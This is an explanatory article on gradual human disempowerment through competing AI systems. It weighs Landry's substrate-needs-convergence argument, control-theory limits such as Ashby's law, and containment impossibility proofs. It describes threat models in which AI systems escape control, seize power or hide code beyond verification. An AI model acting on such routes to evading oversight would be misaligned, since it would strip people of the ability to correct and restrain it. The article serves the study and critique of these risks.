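# Gradual loss of human control through competition among AI systems

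## What gradual loss of control means

Gradual loss of human control is a possible result of artificial intelligence (AI) development in which people would lose their influence over the world bit by bit, without any AI system trying to take it from them. Companies, governments and individuals hand work and decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or faster. As the systems compete and their owners adapt them to one another, arrangements that once depended on people would eventually stop doing so. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how bad it would be.

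The most extreme worry is that AI systems that keep adding means of control against one another could leave a world in which people cannot live. In a small, invented example of this escalation, a bank installs a filter to catch fraudulent payments. Fraudsters use AI to learn which payments get through, so the bank adds another system to detect the probing, and the fraudsters automate their next attempt. Each step is sensible for whoever takes it, but the bank's customers find that ordinary payments fail for reasons no clerk can explain. The question of survival arises if the same escalation continues for decades in trade, defence, law and industry, with machines doing most of the building.

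### Control, feedback and selection

Control is the ability of one system to keep another within a chosen set of states by detecting, predicting and correcting what it does. For example, a driver keeps a car in its lane by seeing it drift, anticipating where it is heading and turning the wheel. A control mechanism is any device, program or institution that exercises control, such as a thermostat, a spam filter or a speed limit that police enforce.

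Control works through a feedback loop, in which the effects of one action inform the next. Someone adjusting a shower feels that the water is too cold, turns the tap, feels the result and turns it again. Engineers describe this using the chosen value *r*(*t*), the actual value *y*(*t*), and the error *e*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) − *y*(*t*). The controller acts to shrink the error towards zero over time. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Control Systems are Ubiquitous* gives the temperature setting of an air conditioner and the destination floor of an elevator as everyday examples.

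Unlike a thermostat, which cancels a change, other feedback loops amplify it. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up the sound and sends it back louder each time, until the loudspeaker howls. The bank and the fraudsters have both kinds of loop. Each side runs a loop that reduces its own errors, and together the two loops escalate.

The loop is longer for an AI system acting in the open world. *The Control Problem* (Ellen, 2023) divides it into five steps: detect what is going on, model the surroundings, simulate what would follow from an action, compare the likely effects with reference values, and correct. A shortfall at any step weakens the whole loop, since a system gains little from good sensors if it cannot act, or from strong actuators if its measurements are out of date.

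Selection is the process by which variants that persist and copy themselves better become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives recipes as an example. A useful recipe helps the people who cook it to flourish, and so it spreads. Computer code can also undergo selection. Ellen's later essay *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* (2025) counts code as having done so when some of it comes to exist more than other code because of its effects in the world.

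Unlike control, selection has no target *r*, such as the temperature set on a thermostat, so it can lead a society to an outcome that nobody chose. It can also act on control mechanisms themselves. If a firm wins business with a new monitoring program, it keeps the program, its rivals copy it, and firms without it lose business. Systems could therefore "keep adding" means of control without anyone planning it.

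Most writers on AI use "loss of control" to mean that people fail to restrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines being in control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly within reach and then reach them reliably. The goals must also require some action, so nobody counts as being in control of the sunrise. Under this definition, people can control a system and still be unable to reach the goal it serves, as when a farmer grows a good harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

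On that view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, which become worse at reaching sound verdicts even though no AI is deciding cases. They add that control comes in degrees and depends on whose control is meant and at what level. Every company in an industry might control its own AI systems while the public loses its ability to get clean water or a fair hearing.

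Some social theorists would argue that there is no control to lose, because nobody ever controlled an economy or a political system. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Watson and Brezovec, which argues that outsiders can disturb such systems but not command them, and recommends watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it instead. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control, which seems right. Voters cannot steer an economy directly, but they have more influence over it in a country where they can vote out a government over the price of bread.

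### Three outcomes, and the gaps between them

Writing on the subject often runs together three outcomes that differ enormously for the people concerned.

In the mildest form of gradual loss of control, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less influence over how the economy develops. Growth may be spectacular even as the share of national income that goes to human labour falls towards zero, and people live comfortably on income from capital, government redistribution or a universal basic income.

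In the middle case, people lose influence and also become poor or unsafe, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is rich by standard measures. In the worst case, humans die out. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, since human flourishing takes a lot of resources.

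Each of these outcomes needs its own argument. To argue that people who are comfortable but have no influence would become poor, one has to show that whoever or whatever controls the resources would stop providing for them, or that the price of essentials would rise above what they receive. To argue that poverty would lead to extinction, one has to show that the deprivation would last and would reach everybody, including those with land, weapons or political connections, because human populations have survived a great deal of misery.

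The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) draw a similar distinction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even by unanimous agreement. People might still be able to steer the change. They call a prepotent technology "unsurvivable" only if it brings about conditions in which humans cannot survive.

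They also mention, and then set aside, a scenario in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does. This may be the most relevant case for gradual loss of control, because it can happen without humanity ever losing the power to stop it.

People disagree about how wide the gaps are. In *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (AI Impacts, 2024), Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart describe the worry that AI will force competitors into results none of them wants. They first counter that worse competition is not obviously an existential threat, and that they know of no case where it turned out that badly. They add that AI might ease some contests, for instance by showing rivals in an arms race where each stands.

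The lack of precedent is fair evidence against jumping from "competition gets worse" to "everyone dies". It is weaker evidence about a world of self-sufficient machines because, as Kulveit and colleagues observe, past societies, however cruel, still needed living people to run them.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed how governments and researchers define loss of control and found no agreed meaning. They proposed three degrees: mishaps that are easy to contain, great but containable damage, and permanent catastrophes such as extinction. They left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Their method might have missed it anyway, because they used economic impact to estimate how severe and lasting a scenario would be, and relative disempowerment could happen during an economic boom.

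### Two meanings of "too complex"

The phrase "an environment too complex for human life" can also mean two things, and the evidence for them comes from different places.

In the physical sense, gradual loss of control means that conditions move outside the range in which humans can live. Critch and Krueger list what humans need: oxygen, liquid water, tolerable air pressure and radiation, digestible food, and the absence of many poisons. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Ellen's favourite example is temperature, because chip production involves heating material above 1,400 °C, while a human body needs something near room temperature throughout its life. *Limits to Control*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a minimum standard for AI safety is that the conditions AI's operations cause must stay within the range humans need.

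Critch and Krueger are worried partly because there are many ways to leave the range of conditions humans can survive, even though each one is unlikely. As an invented example, if ten conditions for human survival each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failing would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The 5% is the weakest part of the argument, because people notice when the air goes bad and usually try to fix it. Critch and Krueger expect an arbitrarily chosen prepotent technology to be as deadly to humans as an arbitrarily chosen planet, but people don't choose technology arbitrarily. They grant that humans might survive a prepotent technology if its makers took enough care to enforce the limits permanently, though they leave open how much care would be enough.

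In the practical sense of losing control, the air and water are fine, but the world has become too fast and opaque for people to secure what they need. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described a small version in 1960, which Critch and Krueger quote. A bottle factory runs automatically for maximum output. Its owner can still stop production, but goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that it should have stopped six months earlier.

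Kulveit and colleagues imagine the same problem across an economy, with financial markets too fast for people to take part in and too complex for them to regulate. Chin and colleagues would call this a lack of "requisite variety", meaning that people no longer have enough capacity to deal with the disturbances they face.

People do not go hungry merely because they cannot understand the systems that supply them. Most people today could not explain how electricity reaches their kitchen. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy they cannot follow to cattle on an industrial farm, which understand nothing of the systems that feed and house them. But the cattle are fed for as long as the farm has a use for them. Loss of control in the practical sense therefore leads directly to lost influence, but it leads to hunger or danger only if the systems that people cannot follow also stop serving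 them.

The two meanings are connected in one way. People who cannot tell what an industrial system is doing will be slow to notice that it is poisoning the water, and even slower to stop it.

### Gradual loss and AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems deliberately seize power. This scenario is more familiar than gradual loss of control. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, gives a standard version. It argues that an AI far more capable than any human would very probably pursue goals, that these would very probably be the wrong goals, and that building such an AI would be lethally dangerous.

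Gradual loss of control does not require a single culprit. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI technology, although no single human or machine agency is the cause. An agent-agnostic process leads to the same outcome whichever agents take part. Competition to produce is one example. If a kinder firm replaced a ruthless one, it would either behave like its rivals or lose its market to them.

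Kulveit and colleagues hold that reliably making each AI system do what its designers intend is not sufficient to prevent gradual loss of control, because every system could be faithful to its owner while competition among the owners led to a result that none of them wanted. The same methods would solve most of the problem if the danger were a scheming AI system.

Gradual loss of control and sudden takeover may also differ in likelihood. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) argues that AI agents are still much less reliable than they are capable, and that this protects against a sudden takeover for now. Making them reliable will mostly involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do, and Skorburg worries more about this rebuilding than about an AI rebellion. Each danger can also make the other worse. For example, a society that had already handed its power grid and courts to machines would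 be easier to seize.

### Origins of the idea, and AI in late 2026

Critch and Krueger's report appeared in June 2020. On 31 March 2021, Critch published his post on multipolar failure, which describes a "production web" of automated companies that supply one another and no longer need people. From about 2022, Remmelt Ellen worked to explain the ideas of the systems theorist Forrest Landry. According to Landry's theory of *Substrate Needs Convergence*, self-sufficient machines would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would act on AI systems. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find his argument unconvincing as it stands. Kulveit and colleagues published their account of the economy, culture and the state in January 2025.

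By October 2026 the subject had reached general news. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Shaun Raviv remarked that big technology companies seemed to release a new AI assistant almost daily. AI models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, often in large teams. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code used to build its successors.

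## The argument that self-sufficient machines would make the Earth uninhabitable

Landry's substrate needs convergence is the most extreme theory of gradual loss of control. A substrate is the material something is made of, which is silicon and metal for a computer and mostly water and carbon compounds for a person. The theory claims that self-sufficient machines would come to reshape the Earth to suit the needs of their substrate, whatever their makers intended.

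Landry made the argument in the dialogue *No People as Pets*, and Roman Yen summarised it for general readers in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. Yen's summary concludes, without qualification, that any attempt to build or use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, eventually ends all carbon-based life on the planet. Will Petillo condensed the argument into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which Ellen checked for accuracy. Petillo tried only to show that the argument is plausible and took no position on whether it is true.

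Self-sufficient machines do not exist yet. They would have to run their own mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations without human labour. In 2025 Ellen did not expect them within the next few years, because full autonomy would, according to *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, result from long tinkering, at first by human workers. The theory applies to one system or many, since even a single superintelligence would be a population of chips, robots and programs that wear out, vary and need replacing.

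### The nine steps

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any system, however intelligent, has limits on how fully it can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and affect the world. | Physical and logical |
| 2 | Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects it cannot foresee. | Mostly follows from step 1 |
| 3 | Through some of those effects, parts of the system come to act more towards growth than the system intended. | Empirical |
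| 4 | Such parts become more common than parts that serve the original goals. | Logical, if the parts can persist and spread |
| 5 | Keeping the original goals would take more control than any system can have. | Logical, according to the theory's defenders |
| 6 | Over time, the parts that best serve their own needs replace the rest. | Follows from steps 3 to 5 |
| 7 | Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions. | Empirical |
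| 8 | Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over life. | Empirical |
| 9 | The machines eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values they started with. | Conclusion |

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Sensors pick up only part of what is happening, with noise, and every model leaves something out. Petillo classes complete prediction with perpetual motion machines and faster-than-light travel, as something no amount of intelligence makes possible. Self-repair makes prediction harder still, because a model of last year's machinery no longer quite fits this year's. But it follows only that some effects will go unforeseen, and those effects might all be trivial.

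They start to matter at step 3, which Petillo supports with analogies from biology. The immune system destroys most cells that turn cancerous, but some escape and kill the patient. Toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite, alters the brains of infected rats so that they find the smell of cat urine attractive. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reproduces in the cat. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* uses the same parasite to show that a tiny piece of code can redirect a far more capable host.

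These cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Petillo acknowledges this limit, and leaves open whether a superintelligence would suppress rogue parts better or worse than a body suppresses cancer. The danger depends greatly on whether an automated economy would produce one dangerous variant a day or one in ten thousand years.

Step 4 is close to a truism, since it mostly restates what selection means. Petillo adds that selection works by degrees, so a part wholly devoted to growth does better than one partly devoted to it. This holds only if the parts survive long enough to spread, and a good enough control mechanism would remove them before then. Step 5 rules out such a mechanism, and both Ellen and the theory's critics call this step the main crux. Petillo gives intuitions for step 5 but leaves out the proof.

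Step 6 follows if the earlier steps hold, but Petillo overstates it by saying that only "maximally efficient" parts remain in the end. Selection is not usually that thorough. Ellen's own essay mentions that the light-detecting cells of the human eye sit behind the eye's wiring, an awkward arrangement that evolution never corrected. However, the theory needs only enough growth-oriented parts to change the planet, even if they are not perfectly efficient.

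For step 7, Petillo, like Ellen, cites chip production, which uses heat and chemicals that would kill a person. But chip factories already operate inside buildings, and people live nearby. The incompatibility becomes deadly only if machines expand until they compete with people for the same land, air and water. The incompatibility still matters a great deal to the theory. When Petillo asked in the comments under the article whether anything similar would apply to bioengineered creatures doing the work of advanced AI, a defender of the theory replied that it would apply little or not at all.

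Petillo leaves the likelihood of step 8 to other writers. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen argues that self-sufficient machines would be better than people at thinking, moving matter and making more of themselves. The machines would then have no use for people as workers, but people's atoms and energy would still be worth taking. Ellen also reports Igor Krawczuk's counter-argument that supply chains without people might cost too much to run, that a company cannot lay off its machines in a downturn, and that human workers heal themselves and cope well with the unexpected. Companies might therefore keep employing people, in worse jobs and with less bargaining power, and never build the self-sufficient machines the theory describes.

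Step 9 also requires a reason to think that machines would expand into even the last forests and cities. Petillo replies that selection acts on every part of the system all the time, so sceptics must show why some places would stay off limits forever. That is a fair demand of someone who is sure that life will survive, but it doesn't support the claim that life will certainly end.

Petillo lists four usual conditions for safe AI: developers can reliably give an AI goals, they know which goals would be acceptable, they choose goals that suit humanity and not only themselves, and people use the safe systems instead of reckless ones. If the nine steps are right, there is a fifth condition, which is that a system that starts out safe stays safe at scale and over the long term.

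### Needs instead of goals

The theory resembles an older idea called instrumental convergence. An AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach that goal. For example, an AI asked to prove theorems might try to acquire more computers.

The substrate needs convergence argument does not require machines to want an uninhabitable Earth. Suppose a software update leads some mining robots to order slightly too many spare parts. These robots break down less often than the others, so the fleet copies their software more, though no robot or engineer intended this. Ellen makes the same point with small dinosaurs, which had no motive to turn the hair-like growths on their forelimbs into feathers for flight.

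Removing all ambition from an AI would prevent instrumental convergence, but the robots that over-order would still spread. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), Ellen argues that alignment researchers have narrowed "control" to mean steering an AI's goals, for instance by giving it values that make it accept shutdown. A control engineer would ask whether the machine's physical effects stay within bounds.

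Ellen lists three other mistakes. Some researchers compare evolution with a control program as if both ran on a computer, but evolution works through every physical interaction between the machines and their surroundings. Some reduce it to random mutations passing from parent to offspring, or to selfish agents competing. Others expect it to be slow among machines because it has been slow among animals, although machines copy code much faster. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* (2025) concedes to Ellen's friends in technical safety that evolution is a crude and slow algorithm, but adds that it is not confined to the code inside a machine.

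This establishes that selection influences more than any control program does. A control program might still prevent the outcomes it targets, just as a gardener can keep the weeds down while controlling very little of what happens in a garden.

One reader of Petillo's article argued that if the theory is correct, an AI that cared about people would work it out and shut itself down, as a decent man might kill himself on learning that he was about to turn into a werewolf. That could happen with a system still inside a laboratory. Another participant replied that if the system had already spread across the world, shutting down might come too late or even make things worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would be the ones left running.

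### Controls on controls

The idea that machines would keep adding control mechanisms is not one of the nine steps. Ellen and Petillo state its premises separately, and the loop below combines them, using the example of a hypothetical chip factory that runs without people.

1. The factory leaks solvent into a river. Its control system adds a sensor, and a program that diverts the waste into a tank whenever the solvent level rises.
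2. The new parts share power, pipes and a network with the old ones, and so can affect them in ways that nobody planned.
3. On cold mornings the sensor reads too high and the tank fills with clean water. When a real leak comes, the tank overflows.
4. The factory adds a second program to check the sensor, and a second tank with its own valves.
5. The second program can fail too, so the factory adds something to check that. Meanwhile, the leaks that continue are the ones that none of the programs can detect.

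The last step draws on two of Ellen's points in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*. First, a controller able to keep up with self-sufficient machinery would also have to learn and maintain itself, so it would need its own controller, and so on without end. Second, a control mechanism removes the harmful effects it can correct, so the ones it can't correct remain. Ellen also expects selection to work against the control mechanisms themselves. A safety system that holds the machinery back would be like a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and machinery without it would spread faster.

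The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs among *n* parts, so ten parts have 45 and 100 parts have 4,950. Ellen writes that longer chains of effects "explode into factorials". If the order in which parts act matters, ten parts have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders.

These are only the possible interactions, and engineers work hard to keep the actual number down. If they divide the 100 parts into ten modules of ten and let each pair of modules communicate through a single connection, there are 450 pairs inside the modules and 45 between them. The total of 495 is a tenth of the original figure. Ellen would reply that heat, vibration and wear also affect parts that aren't designed to interact. That is true, but these effects weaken with distance, and vibration from a part in one building seldom affects a part in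 another.

Whether the loop grows without limit depends on how many new problems each fix creates. Let *r* be the average number of further mechanisms that each new mechanism makes necessary. If *r* is 0.5, a single fix leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two mechanisms in total. If *r* is 0.9, the total is ten. If *r* is 1.1, the total passes 1,200 after 50 rounds and keeps growing. The premises do not establish whether *r* is above or below 1. Modern plumbing, aviation and banking all contain layers of checks upon checks, and most of them have stayed small enough for people to run.

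A defender of the theory, commenting on Petillo's article, argued that stacking one control process on another does not help, because each can miss something at a level nobody thought to check. The example was the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though two earlier disasters had led to closer scrutiny. This is good evidence that extra controls can fail, but the loop requires them to do more harm than they prevent, which the example does not show.

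The loop is more plausible when there are rivals. When a bank adds a fraud filter, fraudsters adapt and the bank needs another filter, whereas a leaking pipe does not adapt to a new sensor. As long as both sides have the resources to continue, *r* stays close to 1 however good the engineering is. Competition among machines is therefore more likely to lead to endless added control than a single system fixing the problems it creates.

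### Wider effects, and the workers who limit them

Petillo later described two views of control. In the "wide-to-narrow" view, a designer surveys a whole field, picks a goal and builds something to reach it, and an error means falling short of that goal. In the "narrow-to-wide" view, the designer sees only a small part of the world and solves a problem there. The solution has consequences far outside that part, and some of them change what later designers want.

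Petillo gives the example of jet aircraft. Engineers have mostly prevented crashes, but they have put far less effort into reducing the harm flying does to everybody else, or into influencing what jets are used for. The plough is a stronger example. It gave farmers more food, which helped produce dense populations, surpluses controlled by elites, and large wars. Those changes then drove further inventions.

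Nobody who built a plough could have foreseen the societies that ploughs made possible. Those societies produced plenty of misery, but they still needed living farmers. Ellen thinks this kind of dependence explains much of the safety people now take for granted.

A critic asked why failures should build up until they kill everyone. Chip factories are highly automated, the critic noted, and their errors do not accumulate until all the staff are dead, because people and machines notice faults and fix them. Ellen agreed that this was part of the explanation, but added that the factories also need people. A factory can replace a worker who dies in a chemical leak, but if too many die, the rest will refuse to come in. The same is true of the miners, builders and power suppliers it relies on, and of much of the economy behind them. This need for workers keeps factories roughly compatible with human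 bodies, even where nobody has identified every hazard. Self-sufficient machinery would remove that pressure and leave only the control mechanisms that detect and correct faults.

This is the most persuasive part of the case, and it does not rely on any theorem about the limits of control. However, it overstates how much restraint on factories would disappear with their human workers. Neighbours, customers and courts also restrain factories, and they could continue to do so after the last employee left, provided that people still had the power to exert that influence.

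Petillo also responds to the objection that the argument would doom humanity even without AI, since people cannot foresee all the effects of what they do either, and they also compete, grow and pollute on a finite planet. Petillo replies that people depend on their surroundings, so they suffer when they ruin them and sometimes learn from it, whereas machines would have no such reason to protect air and water that they do not need.

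The answer works only by relying less on the limits of control and more on the needs of machines. One of Ellen's readers considered the other side of the comparison, and expected that without more powerful technology, human society would fall within a few thousand generations to strange cultures devoted to having as many children as possible. Ellen largely agreed with this prediction. The reader concluded that superintelligent machines would be the ones able to prevent such a drift, because they would be better at predicting outcomes.

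### Restraint, departure and the missing timescale

Mitchell Porter, who debated the theory with Ellen at length, offered the sacred cows of India as a counterexample. The Hindu majority could eat its cattle but has not, which suggests that an intelligent species can collectively restrain itself for a very long time. A civilisation of machines might show similar restraint towards living things.

Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in human evolution, and that cows are mammals with almost the same physical needs as people, who benefit from keeping them. Ellen also noted that some Indians do slaughter or export cattle, and argued that restraint among machines would have to be nearly universal, since a few groups that kept expanding could be enough to kill everyone.

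The last reply is the strongest. The reply about time is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, because 4,000 years is far longer than Ellen gives humanity once the machines are self-sufficient. It works only if selection is far faster among machines than among people. Porter accepted that machines' physical needs create a real pressure, but saw no reason why it must overcome every opposing one. Machines could have something like an instinct against pollution, or many independent safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen answered that such redundancy suits aircraft software, whose code stays fixed, but not machinery that keeps rewriting itself.

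Porter and others also suggested that machines could leave, because the solar system has far more energy and raw material than the Earth. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Some might go, but the ones that stayed would have the Earth's resources to themselves. This is a good answer to anyone relying on departure alone, but it assumes that neither people nor the departing machines would do anything about those that remained.

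The weakest part of the theory is its timing. A reader told Petillo that almost anything possible will happen given infinite time, and that the useful question is whether machines would make the Earth uninhabitable before the universe runs down. Petillo replied that the theory does not depend on infinite time, but gave no figure. In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen says it would take "at most hundreds of years". Ellen argues that machines would start with abilities taken from human data, copy code in milliseconds and reproduce hardware within weeks. They would also change the planet in bigger steps than people have, because its present state is so far from what would suit them. Another reader thought the effect might not be measurable before the sun explodes, billions of years from now.

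Ellen has no calculation of the rate. Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg planned to work on one at a workshop but got distracted by other discussions. The essay instead cites a trend. Technology's energy use has supposedly followed one exponential curve for about 1,000 years, and if it continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years.

A rough calculation counts against this. People now use about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Keeping the surface at 327 °C, the melting point of lead, would take several thousand watts per square metre, more than 100,000 times as much. Energy use would have to grow by about 3% a year to reach that level in 400 years. If it had grown at that rate for the past 1,000 years, all of humanity would have been using about 3 watts at the start, so it cannot have grown that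 fast for the whole period. The trend also concerns technology in general, so it would be poor evidence of how fast selection acts on machines.

### The dispute over "proof"

Petillo distinguishes between showing that an argument is plausible, showing that it is likely and proving it, and notes that some researchers claim to have proved this one. The introduction to *Substrate Needs Convergence* describes a self-sufficient machine system compatible with life as "impossible in principle". People often call something impossible only because they see no way to do it, as they once did with flying machines. Petillo uses the word only for things that involve an unavoidable contradiction, such as perpetual motion.

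Critics have asked to see the contradiction. After what he called a light reading of some of Landry's writing, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, concluded that the entire scientific community would probably consider it crankery. He thought the next step was probably a clearer explanation. Another critic objected that Landry used words such as "proof" and "theorem" in non-standard ways, and that following the reasoning seemed to require reading a 517-page book of Landry's metaphysics. This critic argued that anyone claiming a scientific result has to present it in a form that others can check.

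Ellen replied that Landry's argument is formal reasoning in its own notation, and denied ever having called it a mathematical proof. The two had stopped using the word "proof" to avoid confusion. Ellen also thought that critics were judging the style and the conclusion without examining the steps. When a reader of Petillo's article asked for a link to the proof of step 5, Ellen answered that formal reasoning would be no use to people who did not yet understand the argument's outline. Ellen added that conversations usually failed unless the other person put in at least a fifth of the time Ellen spent explaining.

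Landry has also worked with Sandberg on a mathematical model of whether people could contain such machinery. The critic who objected to the word "proof" expected the result to be sound but only slightly relevant, because its assumptions would be too strong to fit real AI systems.

Ellen is right that an odd style does not make an argument false, and Christiano was judging the writing more than any particular step. But anyone who claims that something is impossible has to prove it, and asking readers for patience is not proof. Without a derivation of step 5 that outsiders can check, the theory is a conjecture about what self-sufficient machines would do. Its best support is the observation that such machines would no longer need people to be alive.

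## Whether enough control is possible in principle

The nine-step argument depends on step 5, the claim that keeping machinery to its original goals takes more control than any system can have. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo calls the shortfall a difference in kind that no extra sensors or intelligence could make up. Petillo also told a critic that the conclusion fails if this step is false.

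The minimum standard for AI safety is that conditions stay within the range humans need. *Limits to Control* requires this to hold forever in theory and for hundreds of years in practice. Ellen had earlier set the practical period at more than a thousand years in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*.

This standard is less demanding than step 5's. Step 5 is about preserving the machines' original goals, but people could survive even if those goals drifted a long way, as long as something kept the air, water and temperature within limits. A proof that goals must drift would therefore not be enough unless it also showed that nothing could keep the drift from making the Earth uninhabitable.

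### Too few responses

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in 1956. "Variety" means the number of different possibilities. In his model, a regulator detects a disturbance and selects a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Ashby assumed that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible disturbances and 50 responses. The regulator must use some response for at least 20 disturbances, because 1,000/50 = 20. By Ashby's assumption, those 20 disturbances lead to 20 different outcomes, so at least 20 outcomes remain. Holding the system to a single outcome would take 1,000 responses.

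The law proves that a regulator with too few responses cannot fully determine what happens, but it does not show that the remaining outcomes are bad. If all 20 are room temperatures between 19 and 21 °C, the differences hardly matter. The assumption also fails in many ordinary cases. A good roof, for example, keeps the floor dry in rain, hail or snow. A regulator can also get many more responses by combining the ones it has, as two valves with 50 settings each have 2,500 joint settings.

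The law supports step 5 only if the disturbances that matter grow faster than the responses as machinery spreads. This could happen, because new machines bring new ways to go wrong as well as new ways to intervene. But the law doesn't specify how fast either grows, and nobody has counted them for an automated economy.

Researchers have begun to measure how far users can control the outputs of existing AI models. *GenCtrl* (2026) treats a conversation with a model as a control system and uses sampling to estimate which outputs a user can get the model to produce. It found that controllability is fragile and varies with the model, the task and the opening prompt. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a test of Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, in which turn-by-turn corrections were meant to make its writing more or less formal. After five turns, the corrections could reach barely half of the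 possible range of formality, at a 95% confidence level.

This measured failure of control involved only one small model and one method of steering. It was also a test of reaching every output, whereas safety requires only the ability to avoid some of them. When there are too many possible outputs to sample, *GenCtrl* recommends sorting them into two groups, such as safe and unsafe. A test using those groups would be much more relevant to survival than a test of formal prose.

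Ashby and Roger Conant published the good regulator theorem in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Ellen cites it as a limit on control, because no controller could contain a full model of something more complex than itself.

Conant and Ashby proved a narrower result about regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. They showed that the simplest of these always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, so one can write its behaviour as a mapping from states to responses. This mapping is all that "model" means in the theorem. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above it has such a mapping, although it contains no information about radiators, windows or the weather. The theorem sets no general minimum for the model's detail, and it does not cover regulators that are good enough but not optimal.

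### Programs that nobody can check in general

Under Rice's theorem, from 1953, no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run for ever.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, presents a version about superintelligence that Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021. The core of such a proof runs as follows:

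1. Suppose that a checker can always tell whether a program will ever harm people.
2. Take any harmless program *P*, and write a new program that runs *P* and then, if *P* finishes, harms people.
3. The new program harms people exactly when *P* finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any such *P* finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

Nobody can build a checker that correctly judges whether every possible program is safe. But an engineer can refuse to run any program that lacks a proof of safety. This rule would reject many harmless programs, but if the proofs were sound, it would never let through a harmful one. Similarly, a building inspector does not need a method for judging every building that anyone could design.

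Proofs about particular AI systems already exist. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) covers neural networks that control physical equipment. Its method is to find a "forward-invariant" set of states, meaning one that the equipment never leaves once inside. If this set, widened by a margin of error, contains no dangerous state, then equipment that starts in the original set stays safe, and nobody has to forecast exactly what it will do.

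The proof applies to a mathematical model of the equipment. Engineers typically train the controller on such a model too, because a partly trained controller could cause a serious accident with real equipment. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the model. For machinery spread across the Earth, the model would have to include much of the Earth.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes to make the problem easier by strictly limiting what AI does autonomously and backing those limits with formally verified properties of programs. It expects this to require designs quite unlike today's. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that verification can go far enough. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including Yampolskiy's. One premise extracted from his interview is that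 a machine able to modify itself can store some of its code elsewhere in the world, where no guarantee about the machine would cover it.

Self-modification is the hard case, and the one Ellen and Landry care about. One answer is to require a new proof before each change. Haider illustrates an obstacle with an imaginary AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can prove the consequences are good. It has to design a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2.0. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so Deep Thought 1.0 cannot simply prove that everything an equally or more powerful system proves is true. It might still prove a narrower claim, such as that its successor will never open a particular valve.

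Haider also derives a limit from the order "Disobey this order", which no machine can obey. But a machine doesn't need to obey that order to keep poison out of a river. Haider concludes that "complete control" is impossible, which means predicting everything an AI does and guaranteeing its safety in all possible scenarios. Haider recommends accepting a small error rate and putting the effort into detecting and limiting deviations. According to step 5, even this would eventually fail, but Haider gives no argument for that.

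The same gap exists in the broadest survey, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), which gathers arguments and evidence from many fields to show that advanced AI cannot be *fully* controlled. Yampolskiy rightly adds that nobody has formally established that superintelligence is controllable, and anyone who plans to build one should have to address that. But the lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible.

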